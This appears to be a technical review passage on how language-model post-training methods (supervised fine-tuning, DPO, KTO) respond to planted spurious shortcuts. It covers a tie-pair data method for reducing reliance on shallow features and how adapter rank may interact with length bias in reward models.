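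The experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* vary the share of training examples that contain a shortcut. They cover three Llama chat models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, and three training methods: supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, DPO, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. These are average accuracies on ordinary test questions when 10% and then 90% of the training examples had the planted pattern:

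| Planted pattern | Supervised | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Mathematics: chosen solutions contain certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Questions about a document: chosen answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions about a document: chosen answers are all "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

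Making the shortcut more common often did no harm, and supervised training sometimes improved. The large drop in the last row makes sense because a model that copies "no answer" will fail to answer ordinary questions. Dates and common words can appear alongside a correct answer, so a model could learn to add them without losing accuracy. The tests would miss this because they measured accuracy, not reliance on the shortcut.

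The paper concludes that preference methods are relatively robust in mathematics, but this may be because they changed the models less. Supervised training made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while DPO made one pass at 3 × 10⁻⁶. DPO's accuracy on the document questions was between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four patterns at the 10% level, as one would expect if training had barely affected the models. The paper does not state whether it used LoRA or full fine-tuning.

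### Adding pairs that should end in a tie

A more direct change to the data is to add pairs in which neither answer deserves to win. In a tie, as Moya and colleagues define it, the two answers have the same substance but differ in shallow features, and a coin toss decides which one to mark as chosen. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss over both possible labels is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)].

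This loss is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 0.69, and rises to 1.13 at m = 2. Training on a tie therefore pushes the two scores together. Because the answers share their substance, the model can do this only by relying less on the shallow features. A tie has no effect if its answers already have equal scores.

Moya and colleagues use this fact to choose which ties to add. They first train a model on ordinary pairs, then select the ties with the largest score differences under that model. They prove that this is the best choice on average among rules that use only the score differences, provided the shallow features of the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as the original data.

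They tested the method by training a one-billion-weight Llama chat model with LoRA and DPO. In one task, the model had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating mattered, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, merely went along with quality in the training data. In the other task, the safer answer was always the right choice and usually contained more copies of an emoji. The test data reversed both correlations. With 500 added ties, accuracy was:

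| How the ties were chosen | Hotels | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| Largest score differences | 92.1% | 68.4% |

For hotels, 300 well-chosen ties did better than 750 random ones. The model, loss and training method were the same in each comparison, so with 500 ties, the choice of ties alone made a difference of 17.5 points. The adapter could evidently learn to rank most hotels by the details that mattered.

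These tasks are easier to repair than ordinary preference data because the researchers knew which details were irrelevant and could change them exactly. Creating two equally good answers that differ in length would require shortening one without removing anything useful. The experiment also trained chat models instead of reward models.

### Could rank matter only when the shortcut is strong?

None of these experiments allows a fair comparison between the effects of a correction and of rank on a reward model. Comparing an 8.7-point gain on hard pairs with the accuracy gaps from planted dates in film reviews would mean little. RM-Bench would be a suitable measure, but no published study appears to have used it to compare reward models that differ only in rank.

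Mateos Salles's image experiment varies both the shortcut and the rank, and measures how each affects the same accuracy gap. Raising the share of training images with a patch from 75% to 100% widened the gap by 74 to 86 points, depending on the rank. Raising the rank from 1 to 16 widened it by less than one point when 75% of images had a patch, and by 12 points when all of them did.

Rank could therefore matter little in reward models too when exceptions to the shortcut are common, and matter more when the shortcut almost always works. It is uncertain whether a higher rank would increase or decrease reliance on the shortcut. In the image experiment, the higher-rank model relied more on the perfect shortcut, while in film reviews with many planted tokens, the gap was usually largest at rank 1.

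Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the benefit of a length shortcut depends on how often the longer answer wins. If it wins 58% of pairs, a model that knows only which answer is longer can lower its average loss by 0.013. If it wins 90% of pairs, the reduction is 0.37, almost 30 times as much. An adapter too small to learn much else would therefore gain far more from using length in the second case. But a small gain does not guarantee that a model will rely little on length, as the ordinary Qwen and Gemma models show.

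Researchers could test this interaction by selecting preference pairs so that the longer answer wins 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and training reward models of several ranks on each resulting dataset. If low rank increased reliance on length only in the 90% condition, a developer could reduce the risk by balancing the data instead of raising the rank.
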